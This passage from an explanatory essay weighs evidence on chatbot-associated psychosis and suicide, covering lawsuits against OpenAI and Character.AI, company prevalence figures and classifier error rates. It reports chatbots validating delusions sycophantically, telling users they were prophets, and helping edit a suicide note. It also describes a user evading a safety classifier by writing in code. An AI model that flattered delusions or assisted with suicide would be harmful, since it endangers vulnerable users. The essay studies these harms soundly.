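Morrin and co-workers describe their findings as "preliminary signal detection" and say the findings show neither how common the harm is nor what caused it. Signal detection means collecting reports to find a possible harm worth testing. Medicine regulators do this with drugs after approval, because a trial with 3,000 participants will probably miss a reaction that affects one person in 10,000. In Britain, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the regulator through the Yellow Card scheme without having to prove that the drug was responsible.

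Regulators can learn something from such reports even if they don't know how many people took the drug. If 10% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs, regulators have a good reason to investigate. The difference doesn't prove that the drug causes liver damage, because a news story linking the two could have prompted the extra reports.

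Nobody can make this comparison with the Human Line accounts, because the form collects only reports of harm from chatbots. ChatGPT appears in 68.1% of the accounts, but it is also the most widely used chatbot. With a general register, researchers could compare the kinds of harm that people report for different chatbots or models. The register would have to record the model and the dates, and people could attach their chat logs.

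A register would also have to remove duplicates. Abesadze and colleagues say they analyzed "35 reported instances" of psychotic symptoms associated with AI, but each instance is a publication, not a patient. Their list includes opinion articles, a survey of 1,004 students and a review of 36 cases from the media. The 38 Danish patients count as one instance, and so do the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied.

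In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) propose adapting the Yellow Card scheme to mental health harms from AI. Clinicians would identify cases and report them in a standard form, researchers and developers would look for the cause and change the models, and regulators would check that the changes had been made. They argue that no group can do this alone, because clinicians see the patients while companies see the conversations. Morrin also co-wrote the report on the drug-induced mania and led the analysis of the 185 accounts, so the three papers are not independent assessments of the evidence.

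Au Yeung and colleagues are cautious about claiming that chatbots cause psychosis, partly because data are lacking on the many people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm. They prefer the term "AI-associated psychosis" to "AI psychosis" because the popular label implies a causal link that nobody has established.

They nevertheless think the evidence is strong enough to change what clinicians ask. When someone develops psychosis or mania, or their behaviour changes markedly, they recommend asking about chatbots as routinely as about drugs and alcohol. Clinicians would ask which chatbots the person uses, for how long and at what hours, whether they have lost sleep, whether they think the AI is sentient, and whether it has influenced important decisions. Clinicians would also ask to see transcripts, with the patient's consent, and find out what happened during any period without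 the chatbot. A patient who got better during two weeks without a phone, while taking the same medication and sleeping no more than before, would provide clearer evidence than Ms. A's case could. If clinicians put the same questions to patients whose illness had not worsened, those patients could also serve as a comparison group.

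## What do transcripts in lawsuits prove?

Researchers can see a chat log only if someone donates it, and doctors can see one only if the patient agrees, but a court can order the company to hand over its own copy. Lawsuits could therefore provide evidence that no donor could, although so far the public has mostly seen passages selected by one side or the other.

### How a transcript reaches a court

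In a lawsuit, the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which passages of a chat log become public first. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT when they searched his devices, and they sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, quote the conversations at length in the *First Amended Complaint*, a later version of the document that opened the case. A complaint sets out what the plaintiffs intend to prove, and no judge checks its quotations against the full log before it becomes public.

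The defendant then chooses its own passages. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the family's original complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". The company cited other parts of the chats in its answer and gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Says Dead Teen Violated TOS When He Used ChatGPT* quotes Ars Technica's observation that nobody outside the case could verify the context OpenAI relied on. In December 2025, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that the court would decide what to make public.

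The fullest records come through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Discovery could show which version of the model produced each reply, which hidden instructions and stored memories it was given, what OpenAI's safety systems detected, and whether any employee saw those results.

This stage has been slow. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) joined Raine and 11 other suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding, over Adam's father's objection. The order paused all 12 cases and barred motions to force disclosure until a judge was assigned. The plaintiffs' lawyers had estimated that eight of the cases would require testimony from at least 20 company staff and 15 experts. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still deciding which lawyers would lead the plaintiffs' side, according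 to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). None of the 12 cases appears to have gone to trial since.

In a 2025 copyright suit, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs to newspapers that were suing it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). OpenAI asked her to reconsider, but she refused because the logs carried no names and a protective order limited their use (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). A similar order in a harm case could supply the comparison group that donated logs lack, so experts could count how often ChatGPT flattered ordinary users or discussed suicide with them. But anonymized logs would not show which of those users later fell ill, and a protective order would probably prevent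 other researchers from using them.

### What a court has to decide about cause

A plaintiff has to show both general and specific causation. Someone who blames a solvent for their leukaemia, for example, must show that the solvent can cause leukaemia and that it caused theirs, since most people with leukaemia were never exposed to it. In an American civil case, the plaintiff must show that each claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence.

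Epidemiology can sometimes supply that probability. As an invented example, imagine that 10 in every 100,000 people who don't use chatbots develop psychosis in a year, compared with 25 in every 100,000 heavy users who are otherwise similar. The relative risk is 25/10, or 2.5. Ten of the 25 would have fallen ill anyway, so the chance that chatbot use caused any one heavy user's illness is:

(2.5 − 1) / 2.5 = 60%

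If nothing else distinguished the plaintiff from other heavy users, that would be enough to win. With a relative risk of 1.5, the chance would be only 33% and the plaintiff would lose. The chance exceeds 50% only when the relative risk is above 2, and some American courts have used that figure as a threshold. The formula can understate the probability because it ignores people who would have become ill anyway but became ill sooner because of the exposure, one of the possibilities Sarma describes. Nobody has yet established a relative risk for chatbot use and psychosis or suicide, so no expert can currently apply the formula with real numbers.

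Judges also decide which experts a jury may hear. The leading federal case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, concerned Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that two families blamed for birth defects. In 1993 the Supreme Court told judges to check that an expert's method is scientifically reliable. The appeals court then excluded the families' experts, partly because they could not show that the drug at least doubled the risk. California's courts, where *Raine* is pending, must likewise exclude speculative expert opinion. An expert who relied on the 19 donated logs to show that chatbots cause psychosis would have to explain how to establish causation without a comparison group.

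Courts may require less evidence of causation when the alleged cause is persuasion. In 2017, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend, in text messages and phone calls, to kill himself. The prosecution did not need a study of how often such messages lead to suicide, because most people accept that one person can talk another into something. A jury might reason the same way about a chatbot that explicitly encouraged suicide. That reasoning would be harder to apply to psychosis, which is an illness rather than a decision.

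### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. Lawyers at Edelson PC say he mentioned suicide 213 times before his death the following April and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They also say OpenAI's automated system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 with confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

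Both sides' counts may be accurate. Fortune (2025), summarizing the complaint, wrote that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources and often did not. If there were about 100 referrals and each answered a different flagged message, about 277 flagged messages still received none. The two sides may also be counting some of the same replies, since a reply that gives the number of the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline mentions suicide and could be counted in both the family's 1,275 mentions and OpenAI's referrals. Chatbots also usually write more than their users, so the six-to-one ratio is a poor guide to who kept raising the subject. Someone with the full log could count how often the user and the chatbot each brought it up first in a conversation.

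Edelson PC's lawyers describe an "unmistakable" escalation in Adam's flagged messages, from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. But they also say that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. If "a few dozen" means about 36 and a "chat" is one message from Adam, about 1% of his messages were flagged in both periods. The increase might reflect a worsening crisis, more time spent with the chatbot, or both. For a safety system, the number matters more than the share, because 20 such messages a week from a 16-year-old are alarming even if most of his other messages are about homework.

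It is also unclear what OpenAI's systems detected while Adam was alive. His parents' lawyers say that the company tracked his crisis "in real-time", but some of their evidence consists of scores from the Moderation API, a tool that outside developers can also use. Anyone with the transcripts could have produced those scores after his death. Only OpenAI's records can show whether its systems produced the same scores at the time and whether anything happened as a result. The lawyers say the last image Adam sent scored 0% for self-harm risk, which supports their argument that the safeguards were defective but also makes it less likely that this image set off an alarm that OpenAI ignored.

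According to the complaint, 67% of Adam's conversations included mental health themes. Sehgal and colleagues found 5.7% among adults with more symptoms of depression. The definitions differ, but Adam was probably a very unusual user. That alone doesn't show whether the chatbot drew him into these conversations or he started them because he was in distress.

In its defence, OpenAI also cites his earlier suicidal thoughts and its terms of use, which prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm, as PolitiFact explains. Gizmodo adds two more rules that the company says Adam broke, one requiring parental permission and one against bypassing safety measures. The same facts can help either side:

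| What the record contains | How it helps the family | How it helps OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11 | He had lived with these thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT | The thoughts had another origin |
| ChatGPT repeatedly referred him to help | The danger was recognizable, yet the conversations went on | It gave him warnings |
| He used ChatGPT in ways the terms prohibit | OpenAI did not enforce its own rules | He had agreed not to do so |
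| He wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him | ChatGPT asked him not to leave it out, and his family might have intervened | He already had plans |

The remark about being 11 appears in both the family's complaint and OpenAI's answer. The complaint quotes it because of the chatbot's reply, which included an offer to help Adam write to his parents. The lawyers marked an omission in that reply, and a reader would need the full log to know whether the missing words referred him to help.

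A complete log could settle most of the dispute about what was said. It would show when ChatGPT gave warnings, what it wrote immediately afterwards and whether Adam found ways around its refusals. But it can't establish whether ChatGPT caused his death, because it doesn't show what he would have done if the chatbot had ended those conversations or if he had never opened an account. OpenAI's lawyers nonetheless argue that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

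His earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle whether ChatGPT caused his death either. American law generally holds defendants responsible for making an existing condition worse, so a jury would have to decide whether he would have died when he did without ChatGPT. That depends largely on evidence from outside the log, such as his medical records and testimony from people who knew him. The jury would also have to weigh events like the recent deaths of his grandmother and his dog, which the complaint mentions.

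### Garcia and the suits of November 2025

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first American wrongful death suit against a chatbot company. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company denied her allegations. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

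There will probably never be such a finding, because Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google in January 2026. A settlement is a contract to end a dispute, and a company can have good reasons to sign one even if it expects to win. Imagine that it sees an 80% chance of winning, that losing would cost $50 million and that the trial would cost $5 million either way. On average, going to trial would cost it:

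0.2 × $50 million + $5 million = $15 million

Settling for $10 million would be cheaper, even without counting the bad publicity. A family may accept less than it thinks it is owed to avoid years of litigation. A settlement also ends discovery, so internal records that might have resolved the factual questions can stay private.

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had brought Garcia's case, filed seven suits against OpenAI. Four concern people who died: Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks sued over their own injuries. In a motion published with the order of the Superior Court of California, the lawyers say that all seven cases, like Raine, involve GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025.

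The motion is a poor source for clinical facts. It attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight people, but this is not a recognized diagnosis. One of the eight is Adam Raine, whose parents' complaint centres on suicidal thoughts instead. The motion also gives Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. The lawyers claim that ChatGPT's design puts "a significant percentage of the U.S. population" at serious risk, which eight cases cannot establish.

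Brooks's suit relies partly on comparing him before and after an alleged change to ChatGPT. His *Amended Complaint* (2025) says that he used ChatGPT for nearly two years to draft emails and help with work before the product changed without warning. This is better evidence than a log that starts on the first day of a crisis, because traits of his that stayed constant cannot by themselves explain why the trouble began when it did. But something else in his life could have changed at the same time. Brooks also appears in press reports and in Adler's analysis, and he helped Moore and colleagues find participants, so his lawsuit adds little independent evidence.

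### How lawyers choose cases

Lawyers choose cases by outcome even more strongly than researchers do. Five of the eight people in the motion had died, compared with one suicide among the 19 donors studied by Moore and colleagues and four among the 185 accounts analysed by Morrin and co-workers. A law firm that pays for a case itself has reason to prefer severe harm, a transcript that will shock a jury and a defendant that can afford to pay. The firms behind the November suits said they were investigating "dozens" of other possible claimants. Moore and colleagues explained why they excluded some of the logs they received, but lawyers don't have to publish their reasons for turning people away, so outsiders can't tell how the filed cases differ from the rest.

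The complaints are also not independent of one another. The two firms write that the first suit against OpenAI "built in large part on" the earlier Character.AI case. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in their complaints, which came from the same outside lawyers. Where the complaints describe the same pattern in the same words, they are closer to one allegation than to eight.

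### What a verdict would mean

A verdict would carry more weight than a complaint or a settlement, because both sides would have questioned the witnesses and seen the same records. It would still answer only a narrow question about one person. Because jurors have to say yes or no, counting verdicts can give a badly distorted estimate of how many people were harmed. In the invented example with a relative risk of 1.5, chatbots caused a third of the heavy users' illnesses, but juries with only the statistics to go on would rule against every plaintiff. With a relative risk of 2.5, they would rule for every plaintiff, including the 40% who would have fallen ill anyway.

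Two courts may also consider different questions about the same conversations. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had used ChatGPT, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state case centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal case on whether it contributed to his. In April 2026, a federal judge let the federal case continue alongside the state case because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything (Daily Journal, 2026). One jury could find for the plaintiffs and the other for OpenAI without contradicting each other.

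The states' new suits depend less on proving what happened in one person's mind. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. Consumer protection laws often let a state win such a case without proving that the false claim injured a particular person. The states would still need to show what OpenAI promised and what it knew, but they could use transcripts simply as evidence of what ChatGPT wrote.

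## Can anyone tell how common the harm is?

Nobody can currently tell how common the harm is. Donated logs don't provide a rate, because nobody knows what share of all affected users the 19 people studied by Moore and colleagues represent. The same logs would be consistent with about 19,000 affected people if one in 1,000 ended up in the study, or about 1.9 million if only one in 100,000 did.

### What the companies have counted

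Only the companies can study everyone who uses their chatbots, and at first they did not look for this kind of harm. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so about 560,000 people showed possible signs of psychosis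 or mania and 1.2 million showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Futurism's *By the Numbers* put the second figure at 2.4 million, twice as many, perhaps because someone had added in the emotionally attached users.

A weekly share of 0.07% could mean a yearly share anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, to about 3.6%, if different people do each week. OpenAI also took these measurements after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model, whereas in the 19 donated logs, most of the messages whose model is known came from exchanges with GPT-4o. OpenAI has published no comparable figure for the spring of 2025, when many of the best-known cases began.

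Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, counts conversations instead of people. Moore and colleagues cite its estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", in which people seek emotional support, advice or companionship. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

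Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for "reality distortion" in 0.076% of conversations, which Anthropic gives as "roughly 1 in 1,300". In some of these, Claude told users that ordinary glitches and coincidences proved a conspiracy against them, or confirmed that they were prophets. But the severe category also includes a chatbot giving fabricated information. Among the moderate and severe cases, the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. A chatbot that calls a user's ex-boyfriend a narcissist may do harm, but this is very different from a delusional spiral.

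Anthropic's rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher overall rate even if it answered exactly as Claude does.

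*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to connecting usage data with how people feel. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations and offered users a short pop-up survey. They received 4,076 answers, which they could link to the users' accounts. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend also had more conversations in which they sought support or expressed affection.

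Phang and colleagues then examined about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of them almost never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users or all messages would not reveal this small group. The survey is weaker evidence of how many such users there are, because people chose whether to answer, and only around 400 both answered and had mostly English conversations that the team could analyse.

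### Why rare events defeat a classifier

Companies produce such figures much as Moore and colleagues labelled the donated logs, by using a model to flag messages or conversations that match a definition. Two numbers describe how well the model does this. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged.

Suppose that 0.05% of users are truly in crisis and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million users, it would produce these results:

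| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 998,500 | 998,550 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 450 of the 1,450 flagged users (31%) are in crisis. The classifier wrongly flags only one healthy user in 1,000, but healthy users outnumber those in crisis 2,000 to one. A company that reported the share of users flagged as the share in crisis would give a figure of 0.145%, almost three times the true one.

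If the company knows its error rates, it can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, this gives (0.145% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.05%. But the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the company assumed a rate of 0.05% instead, it would estimate the true share at 0.106%, more than double. If the rate were really 0.145%, there might be nobody in crisis.

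The same doubt applies to OpenAI's 0.07%. A classifier that wrongly flagged seven users in 10,000 would produce this figure even if nobody was ill. OpenAI acknowledges the problem, compares it to testing for a rare disease, and warns that its estimates may change materially. It does not give the sensitivity or specificity of its classifiers, or say whether it corrected the 0.07% for false alarms.

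Checking the false-alarm rate would take a large test. If a classifier raises no false alarms among *n* healthy people, statisticians can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that false alarms make up no more than a tenth of a reported rate of 0.07%, a company would need to test about 43,000 healthy users without a single false alarm. Heavy users make this harder because every message is another chance for a false alarm. If that chance is one in 100,000 per message, someone who sends 100 messages a week has about a one in 1,000 chance of being wrongly flagged that week.

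One company has published such a test on real conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones the classifier had flagged, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The classifier had flagged all six, along with five others, so its precision was 54.5% despite a specificity of 99.2%. On a general chatbot where only 0.05% of conversations were true cases, about 6% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

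Stamatis and colleagues deliberately accepted these false alarms because clinicians were going to review the flagged conversations anyway. That makes sense for finding people who need help, but it means the raw count of flags can't be used to measure how common the harm is.

Classifiers also miss people. One Ash user invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting on them. When the user later wrote only in this code, the app's separate safety classifier did not flag the messages. The random sample contained only six true cases, so the confidence interval for the other classifier's sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%, and it might miss almost half of true cases.

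Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would pass on all but the severe cases, which are the ones that matter here. Rating a moderate case as severe also counts as agreement, and if moderate cases are much more common than severe ones, a few such errors could considerably inflate the estimated rate of severe cases.

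### Similar numbers for different things

Published estimates also differ because researchers define a case differently. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. In 0.21% of them, a real person was explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, while 4.90%, 23 times as many, touched on mental health in any way.

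Even the higher figure may be mostly false positives. In a test against human readers, the classifier had a specificity of 95%, so it would flag about 5% of conversations even if none were about mental health. But the test may not be comparable to the main results, because its accuracy figures imply that the classifier flagged about 13% of the 370 test conversations, compared with 4.90% overall.

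Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found surveys reporting that between 3% and 70% of AI users turn to it for their mental health, and settled on about 27%. According to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), 37% of 2,000 British adults in one survey had done so at least occasionally. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's 2.9%, which is a share of conversations, not of people. Someone who has 100 conversations with a chatbot, three of them about feeling low, counts as a yes in the survey, but only 3% of their conversations count towards Anthropic's figure.

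The figures for delusions and psychosis look closer together, which is misleading:

| Source | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Active users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | One week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Messages with such signs | One week | 0.01% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 12–19 December 2025 | 0.076% |
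| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations in which users seemed to have adopted or acted on distorted beliefs | 12–19 December 2025 | 0.048% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use, according to their notes | December 2022 – April 2026 | 0.013% |
| Aarhus University | Psychiatric patients possibly harmed in any way by chatbot use | September 2022 – June 2025 | 0.07% |

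The Danish figure from Aarhus is identical to OpenAI's, but only by chance, since the two count different people, events and periods.

Bergson and colleagues nevertheless write that their 0.013%, from the health records at Vanderbilt, "converges" with OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's closest figure, 0.01%, is a share of messages, not patients. Its share of users, 0.07%, is about five times the Vanderbilt figure and covers only one week. The Vanderbilt search covered roughly 176 weeks, so its 28 cases in 215,712 patients average about 0.00007% a week. OpenAI's weekly figure is nearly 1,000 times as high, and would still be almost 100 times as high if each patient's symptoms lasted ten weeks.

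Despite this gap, the two figures could both be right, because a clinician's note that a chatbot made someone's psychosis worse is much stronger evidence of harm than a flagged chat, and clinicians miss most chatbot use. The similarity between 0.013% and 0.01% is a coincidence.

### Distress that users bring with them

Even a perfect count of users in crisis would not show how many people were harmed. OpenAI's estimates include people who were ill before they used ChatGPT and people to whom it gave good advice, although Futurism called the figures perhaps the clearest insight yet into crises that unfold after a sycophantic chatbot validates delusional beliefs. If one user in 300 had a long-standing psychotic illness, and a fifth of them showed signs of it in their chats in a given week, they alone would account for the 0.07%.

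OpenAI measures its chatbot's replies in such conversations, but the results it publishes don't show how common the harm is. It reports that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in real mental health conversations, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 30% to 10.5%, or from 3% to about 1%. The standard is also uncertain, because clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

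Some illness would coincide with chatbot use by chance. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. International research suggests that around 27 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year, though the rate varies widely between places and age groups. If ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, we would still expect this many new cases among its users every year:

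900,000,000 × 27 / 100,000 = 243,000

Even at half that rate, more than 120,000 users would become psychotic each year. Most of them would have used ChatGPT only for things like recipes and emails. But if one in 100 was using it intensely at the time, coincidence alone would produce about 2,400 cases a year at the full rate. That is more than all the people who have contacted the Human Line Project and all the patients found in the Danish and Vanderbilt records combined, so a few hundred such cases, however striking, are not enough to show that chatbots cause psychosis.

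By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised the risk of a first psychosis by 10% among its users, it would cause about 24,000 extra cases a year. These would be very hard to see in national statistics because they would be spread over many countries with different health systems and incomplete records. The calculation also accounts only for the timing of an illness, not for a log in which the chatbot supplied the delusion or told a patient to refuse medication.

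Researchers need to know how people were doing before they used the chatbot, and what else happened to them, to distinguish harm from coincidence. Usage data rarely includes this information. Phang and colleagues followed their heavy users over three months and found a small group whose conversations became steadily more emotional, but the researchers could not tell whether the model's behaviour or events in the users' lives caused this.

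Sharma and colleagues tried to find harm directly by looking for users who expressed regret or acted on false beliefs. They consider their 0.048% a likely lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it so. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms would inflate the estimate, and nobody has shown which effect is larger. Privacy rules also limited the team to one conversation at a time, so they could not tell whether a user already held a belief the week before, or whether 50 troubling conversations came from 50 people or from one.

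### Who decides what outsiders learn

A company chooses the definition, the cutoff, the week it measures and whether to publish. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. If it announced next year that the share of users with possible psychosis had fallen to 0.03%, outsiders could not tell whether users were doing better or the company had narrowed its definition. OpenAI's February update gave a new count of users but no new shares. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, published in November 2026, still relied on the estimates from October 2025. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) says that OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026.

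User complaints would not show how common the harm is, because a person in a delusional spiral may be delighted with the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

Outsiders have gained some access. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to make its simulated users in crisis more realistic. In August 2026, it published a dataset describing how real people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, along with a template of its legal agreements with the companies for other researchers. But according to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned the chats themselves and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, not conversations. Transluce therefore could not check whether flagged users were really in crisis or look for users in crisis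 whom the companies had missed.

Journalist Laura Reiley's daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, died by suicide in February 2025. Reiley later discovered that Sophie had discussed her suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT and that it had helped edit her suicide note. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Reiley has urged OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died. This would include people who can never donate a log themselves. To calculate a rate from these conversations, researchers would have to match accounts to death records for a whole population of users, including those who died of other causes, and compare them with users who are alive.

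Governments can compel disclosure. Several American states sent OpenAI a subpoena about its users' safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026), but what investigators obtain may never become public. California's Senate Bill 243, as passed in 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to report to the state every year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will count referrals rather than people or harms, and a company that gets better at recognizing distress will report more of them. In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks, including those to mental health. The article covers only services the European Commission has designated, and lawmakers wrote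 it with social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind.

McBain and colleagues propose that everyone report results in the same three tiers: crises, conversations in clinical terms, and broader emotional conversations. This would make companies' figures easier to compare, and a register like the Yellow Card scheme could pick up new kinds of harm. But neither would show how many people a chatbot had harmed. To estimate that, independent reviewers would need to read a random sample of conversations, with users' consent, including many that the classifier had not flagged. In the worked example, only one unflagged user in 20,000 is in crisis, so the reviewers would have to focus on users who scored just below the cutoff. They would also need to ask the same users about their health at the start and months later. Phang and colleagues have shown that OpenAI can link survey answers to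 accounts.

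## Does harm rise with use, or follow changes to the models?

Logs from affected users cannot show whether harm rises with use, because every donor was harmed and most were heavy users. Donors shared very different numbers of messages, but those numbers are a poor measure of use, since a heavy user can share just one conversation.

Heavy use may also be a symptom. The log of someone who is becoming manic could show messages and delusions increasing together even if the chatbot had no effect on that person.

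Data on length of use have similar problems. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, the median was 12 months among the 64 people whose accounts included it, and Morrin and co-workers suggest that risk may emerge over sustained use. But many unharmed people have used chatbots for that long. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users without selecting them for harm, and 49.5% had used the service for more than a year. The two groups mostly used different chatbots, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that the affected users had used chatbots for unusually long.

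### What counts as the dose

A drug's dose is the amount of its active ingredient, but nobody knows what the active ingredient of a chatbot would be. Researchers usually measure time or frequency of use because people can report these in a survey. But of two people who each spend two hours a day with ChatGPT, one may be debugging software while the other is planning a wedding with one of its personas.

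Dose could be measured by intimacy or by exposure to sycophantic replies instead of by hours of use. Exposure to sycophantic replies depends on the model as well as the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, in an experiment and then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. It reports that 73.5% of the others were less sycophantic than the average of the first two. An hour with one chatbot can therefore expose a user to more sycophancy than an hour with another.

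Researchers who measure exposure to sycophancy have to choose between the number of sycophantic replies and their share of all replies. Suppose one person receives 70 sycophantic replies out of 100 and another receives 200 out of 1,000. The second person has received more of them, but the first may be at greater risk if harm depends on how rarely the chatbot disagrees. A study that finds no link between harm and hours of use has not tested whether harm rises with either measure.

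The model name in an export also isn't enough to establish what a user was exposed to. Willison (2025) notes that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates by May 2025, so two logs could both list "GPT-4o" even though the chatbot behaved quite differently in each.

### Surveys of people across the range of use

Surveys can include light users and people who are well. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, asked 20,847 people in April and May 2025 how often they used AI and measured their depressive symptoms with the PHQ-9, which is scored from 0 to 27. After adjustment for age, income and similar characteristics, daily users scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used AI, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than never-users. If symptoms rose steadily with use, the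 second figure would be larger than the first, although the confidence intervals are wide enough to hide a modest rise.

People who used AI for personal purposes had slightly more symptoms, while use for work or school showed no such link. But Perlis and colleagues surveyed each person only once, and they say their results fit equally well with depression leading people to use AI more.

A cohort study can better show which came first. Zhang and colleagues invited their 1,182 Character.AI users to a second survey about 12 months after the first. The baseline answers extend the earlier survey of the same service. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. None of the three had a significant direct association with well-being a year later. People whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average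 later scored 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being, a difference that chance could easily explain.

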